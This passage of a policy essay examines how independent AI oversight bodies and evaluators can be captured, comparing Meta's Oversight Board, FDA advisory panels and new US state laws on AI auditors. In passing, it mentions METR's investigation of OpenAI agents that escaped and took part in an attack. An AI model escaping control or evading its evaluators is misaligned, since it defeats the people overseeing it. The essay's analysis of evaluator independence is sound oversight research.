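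An irrevocable trust protects the money the board already has, but it does not guarantee the next payment. Upfront fees for credit ratings have the same limit. The board's reorganisation may have made the pressure of depending on the next payment more direct, because its co-chairs, who help decide cases, recently joined the body that manages its budget. This gives them control over how the board spends its money, but they also have to think about where the next payment will come from.

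The pressure hasn't visibly made the board less critical of Meta. In early 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, for example by allowing users to call gay people mentally ill. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the board responded with 17 recommendations. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for wrongly restricting a protest group's Instagram account in the United States and the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It also complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well it protects elections, which the board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election.

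A more serious weakness is that the board depends on Meta to answer questions about cases and to provide data on whether its recommendations worked. The board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

Meanwhile, the board's responsibilities have grown. In 2026 it began reviewing Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts, and the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another such case on 2 December. More work with less money could weaken the board even if Meta never rejects a ruling.

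The board is also looking beyond Meta. In July it published findings that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes this as an attempt to extend the board's influence. The board then published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). Platformer mentions the option of a new organisation, created by the trust, that would do similar work for other technology companies. Having several clients would make the board less dependent on Meta, but it would have to persuade companies to hire it.

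Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues that clarity about decisions and structure "demonstrates that an institution has avoided capture". This is too strong, because outsiders can look for signs of leniency in published decisions but can't tell from them which questions the company never referred.

### Are advisers ignored or won over?

None of these five bodies is known to have softened its advice to please the company. Google closed two of them, Axon overrode its board, and OpenAI went against its council's advice for a while. Meta follows its board's rulings on posts but has delayed or rejected many of its broader recommendations. On this evidence, councils fail mostly because companies ignore them, give them narrow powers or shut them down.

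But the evidence is biased towards that conclusion, because conflicts get reported. The public knows about Axon's board because most of it resigned, and about OpenAI's council because its objections reached a newspaper. A council that had grown friendly with a company would approve its plans quietly, and few outsiders would hear of it, so five well-known cases can't show how common that is.

Drug advisory committees provide a better test because their members vote on the record and disclose their financial ties. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks these panels of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. In 2014 the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a study of nearly 1,400 members who voted between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the usual odds of voting in its favour. Members who sat on an advisory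 board for that company and none of its competitors had 4.97 times the usual odds. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias.

Odds ratios are easier to read as probabilities. Take a member who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way:

any tie to that company alone: 1.49 / (1 + 1.49) = 0.60

advisory board of that company alone: 4.97 / (1 + 4.97) = 0.83

These are associations, and selection may explain some of them, because a scientist who already believes in a company's drug is more likely to join its advisory board. Still, an adviser paid by a single AI lab would resemble the most biased group in the study, and a lab that wanted sympathetic advisers would get them whether payment makes advisers sympathetic or sympathetic people are more likely to join.

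The bias doesn't necessarily change the outcome. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would have made many votes less favourable to the drug but would not have reversed any majority.

The FDA also overrules its advisers fairly often. Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that it disagreed with 22 percent of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that it was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. Unlike the FDA, which doesn't earn money from the drugs it approves, a company earns money from the products it releases, so when it overrules its advisers, it is more likely to do so in favor of release.

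Advisers can therefore be won over, and this happens more often than one would guess from the famous cases. But protecting advisers' independence would not have saved the councils at Google and Axon, because their members were already independent enough to cause the companies trouble.

### When resignation works as a check

Axon is the best example of resignation working, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. Nine advisers left together and explained why in public. They had careers elsewhere, so they didn't need Axon. The company sells to police forces and city governments, which have to answer to the public. The school drones were still only an idea, so Axon lost little by pausing them.

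Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's council shows that a single departure puts much less pressure on a company than a group departure. Google kept the other members for several more days and dropped the council only as the employee petition grew. At OpenAI, any member who left because of adult mode did not make the reason widely known. A quiet exit puts no pressure on a company and may even help it, because the remaining members are likely to be the ones who object least.

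Council members can also use resignation only once. Axon's former board members could criticise the facial recognition test in Edmonton, but they no longer had any right to hear about such plans in advance or vote on them. If they had stayed, they might have lost that argument too. Members who expect several disputes have to decide which one is worth resigning over, and the company may guess that they will keep holding off in case a worse one comes.

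Members would find it easier to use a right to publish dissent than to resign. Meta's Oversight Board has this right and has repeatedly rebuked the company without anyone resigning. But a company can get used to repeated criticism. Meta still hasn't published the measures the board requested in response to the Brazilian election four years ago.

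## Laws and standards for AI evaluators

Advisory councils, METR and OpenAI's other assessors depend on companies that agreed to work with them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Other lawmakers have written or proposed rules for the organisations that would do this kind of work, often called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

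An independent verification organization (IVO) is a licensed body of outside experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. Kalkar and colleagues argue that each finding should apply only to one version of a system in one particular use, and that regulators, courts and insurers should decide how to act on it.

### The rules compared

The table covers four US state laws or pilots, a federal bill and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Connecticut and federal measures, and Charnock and colleagues describe the EU code. A dash marks anything unconfirmed.

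| Measure | Compulsory? | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Test of independence | Rotation, cooling-off or back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | Developer | No financial interest in either direction; pay can't depend on results | None |
| California SB 813 | No | Company | Company, at market rates | No operational dependence; pay can't depend on results | None in the act |
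| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029 | Left to the market | – | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity | No job talks during an audit |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No, a pilot | –, but the state approves up to five IVOs | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | –, but the Commerce Department licenses IVOs | – | – | – |
| EU code of practice | For companies that sign it | Signatory arranges the evaluation | – | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | – |

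### Illinois lets the developer choose

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits. The audit rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

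Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the findings. The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

A fixed fee doesn't remove the financial pressure on an auditor to write a mild report. If an audit costs $2 million, and the auditor thinks it has a 90 percent chance of being rehired at the same fee after a mild report but only 50 percent after a harsh one, then a harsh report lowers its expected revenue from the next audit by $800,000.

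expected fee next year after a mild report: 0.9 × $2 million = $1.8 million

expected fee next year after a harsh report: 0.5 × $2 million = $1 million

The harsh report costs the auditor $800,000 in expected income, although both sides have obeyed the law. Factories in Gujarat had the same power over their auditors, and most of the false reports disappeared under a system that removed that power.

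The law is stronger on access. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the act. The auditor's report must describe its methods, name the people involved and list their conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, so it can't quietly withdraw, as companies could from METR's four-company assessment. But the developer makes the redactions, and they also apply when the state asks to see the report.

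The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so a developer with weak rules could pass by following them. But the same section bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should let auditors compare a developer's public claims with its private evidence. METR did this when it criticised Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

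Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher figure is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so a developer may worry more about the publicity than the fine.

### California's voluntary scheme

Sen. Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, which his office describes as a voluntary framework. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) does not require companies to use independent verification organizations (IVOs). It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them.

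A company might volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. An early version of the bill would have given companies a defence against some lawsuits if a state-approved body had certified their model. A later version would have had courts presume that these companies had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This change probably reduces the risk of capture, because a certificate that blocked lawsuits would give companies more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Connecticut's pilot also offers verified companies some help in civil cases.

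California's test of independence is broader than Illinois's. The agency must consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A strict reading could exclude some of the best evaluators. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR takes no money from labs, but without those credits it would have needed another way to analyse the records. The agency will have to decide how much dependence of this kind to accept.

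From 2029, the second California law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. Earlier versions also barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, or from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), lawmakers removed both limits. The final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while they are taking part in its audit, but they could apparently do so as soon as the audit ends.

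The law still bans audits by anyone whose relationship with the company would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. That might exclude a recent employee, but someone would have to argue each case, so a fixed waiting period is easier to enforce.

### Accenture and the White House accord

Until these laws take effect, labs mostly choose their own evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting company. Kalkar and colleagues describe the partnership, which Anthropic pays for, as a way to create a full-service evaluation practice.

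Accenture's contract wouldn't necessarily break the Illinois rule, which allows developers to pay auditors. A ban on "financial interest" would more clearly cover an auditor that owned Anthropic shares than one that hoped to keep Anthropic as a client. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. American law already bars financial auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit.

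Leading labs and the Trump administration have also endorsed a voluntary accord, which OpenAI cited when announcing its four assessors. Kalkar and colleagues worry that the accord supports self-regulation and will devalue independent verification. The accord may at least have helped bring those assessors into OpenAI, and Apollo was willing to criticise the company publicly. But a voluntary accord gives evaluators no recourse if a lab narrows their access.

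### Equity, recusal and cooling-off

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI evaluators, sets minimum conditions for a credible evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises them:

- **Access:** evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internals.
- **Resources:** they have enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests.
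- **Autonomy:** they control the scope, the methods and how they present the results.

Under the standard's recusal rule, people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly owns equity in it. Illinois requires the audit report to disclose such a conflict but does not clearly ban it. Anthropic's stock market listing should make the recusal rule easier to follow for former employees who want to become evaluators, because listed shares are easier to sell than private ones.

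*Frontier AI Auditing* would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing in either direction. It also proposes standard contract terms. If every auditor requires the same access and publication rights, a lab can't shop for one that accepts less, though it could still shop for one that is more lenient in its judgments. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, showing how much an audit relied on the company's own information. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

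Charnock and colleagues present rotation and cooling-off periods as options for evaluators working inside a lab. Different evaluators could do each review, or evaluators could be required to wait before joining the lab they assessed or one of its competitors. The American cooling-off rule for bank examiners covers only the bank they oversaw. Including competitors would close that gap, but in AI it would rule out most of the employers that want evaluators' skills.

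Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and these groups would have to follow the rules it proposes. Their experience is valuable, but evaluators may find it easier to support disclosure rules and cooling-off periods than a system that assigns evaluators to jobs.

### A fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose such a system. Companies would have to pay for evaluations but could not choose who does them:

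1. A law requires companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund. The fees vary with the amount and complexity of the work.
2. A separate body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for what kind of work.
3. Qualified evaluators bid for a job by submitting a plan of the tests they would run and the evidence they would need.
4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms compares the plans on technical quality, security, expertise and staffing. It compares prices only among bids that are good enough.
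5. The fund's administrator assigns the job and pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages, whatever the findings.

A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or without the right qualifications, but it couldn't otherwise ask for a different one. If the company refused to share evidence, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by withholding documents.

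This is the AI proposal closest to the system tested in Gujarat. It also sets aside money for repeating evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. The body that qualifies evaluators would also review a random sample of their work. The repeated evaluations would be the more useful check, because a review of an evaluator's files can miss a bad test behind a tidy report.

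The researchers in Gujarat used a lottery and a flat fee, while this committee would use its judgment and consider price. Judgment makes sense when evaluators have different skills, but it gives labs someone to lobby. The committee could reduce that risk by choosing by lottery among all the bidders that meet the standard.

The funding has precedents. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the motor industry and the US government, but separate committees judge the research. AI has no equivalent institutions yet. Neither Illinois nor California adopted a fund, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies their plan needs don't exist.

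### Are there enough evaluators?

The number of evaluators needed depends on what they have to do. Suppose a law like the FRONTIER AI Act covered six developers and required two assessments of each a year. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Twelve assessments of that size would take 336 person-weeks, or seven people working 48 weeks each. Putting six evaluators permanently inside each of the six labs would take 36 people, more than METR's technical staff of 25.

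Regular audits of narrow questions therefore look feasible even with today's workforce, though continuous oversight of every lab would need many more evaluators. The fund could pay for training and help new organisations start. Kalkar and colleagues also want to let evaluators share a job as a consortium, so that a small group with one rare skill could take part.

Kalkar and colleagues also cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and lab employees often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, which could produce a "monoculture". A ban on owning shares doesn't address this. Bringing in people from other fields would help, but nobody has a good way to measure an evaluator's ideological conflicts.

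Testing evaluators' work may be easier than judging their beliefs. Forensic laboratories test their examiners' skill, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding similar test cases among evaluators' ordinary work. Such tests can reveal that an evaluator missed a planted flaw, whether the cause was friendship, ideology or a weak method. If labs still chose their evaluators, however, published scores might help them find the weakest. The scores would do more good if they went to an administrator who assigns the work.

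### Knowledge and secrets

Replacing evaluators means losing what they know about a lab. Evidence from financial auditing suggests that this is a real drawback, especially in the first years after a change of firm. Charnock et al. suggest that where rotation isn't practical, the evaluators' colleagues who don't work inside the lab could review the findings. This keeps the knowledge and adds a fresh opinion, but those colleagues still work for an organisation that wants to keep its access to the lab.

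Rotation also creates a security problem. An evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI might know how Anthropic trains its models, whereas a nuclear inspector who moves to another plant is unlikely to carry valuable trade secrets. Rules against copying documents don't stop the evaluator from remembering. Rotating evaluators to work that doesn't involve a rival would be safer, but it takes more people. Cooling-off periods help with both co-option and security, and Charnock and colleagues include them among the protections for labs' intellectual property.

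Illinois lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking, stop them from removing documents and require them to work on its premises. These are reasonable precautions, but a developer could also use them to make a thorough audit slow and difficult. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that qualifies evaluators carry out the security checks, and that the arbitrator settle disputes over access. A developer would then have to convince someone else that a restriction was necessary.

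### Who licenses the evaluators?

Licensing moves some of the power over evaluators from labs to another body, which labs could also try to influence. California's agency must convene working groups on its standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers have knowledge the agency needs. They may also expose a rule that favours one company over the others, but all the companies benefit from lenient rules.

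An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to set minimum and advanced standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law gives the job to an existing agency. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. A nonprofit can pay higher salaries than many agencies and may be safer from political interference, but the public can't vote out its leaders.

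At the federal level, the FRONTIER AI Act would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, develop evaluation standards. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also have CAISI license evaluators, and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection might encourage honest criticism, but it would weaken the threat of lawsuits, which may help keep American financial auditors careful.

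CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has also relied on labs' cooperation to test unreleased models. An institute that needs this cooperation could hesitate to license an evaluator the labs dislike, so a licensing body should have either a legal right to the information it needs or no need to test models itself. Kalkar and colleagues choose the second option.

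Staff also move between these institutes and the labs. Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust in 2024 to lead AI safety at the US institute, and later joined OpenAI's board. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, went to work for Anthropic in 2025. In Britain, Geoffrey Irving came to the institute from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. These moves don't show that either institute was lenient. Governments would struggle to test advanced models without hiring people who have worked on them, but the people who license evaluators would need cooling-off rules at least as much as the evaluators do.

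Several governments working together don't necessarily provide several independent checks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined three joint tests by an international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated data, but there is no record that it ran a model. Listing more institutes on a report wouldn't make it more likely that someone had caught a mistake by the leading ones.

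Having two licensing bodies judge the same evaluators separately would be more informative, because comparing their decisions could show which body was lenient. Comparing state and federal ratings of the same banks revealed this about bank supervisors. The Great American draft would override some state AI laws, so it could prevent such a comparison for AI evaluators.
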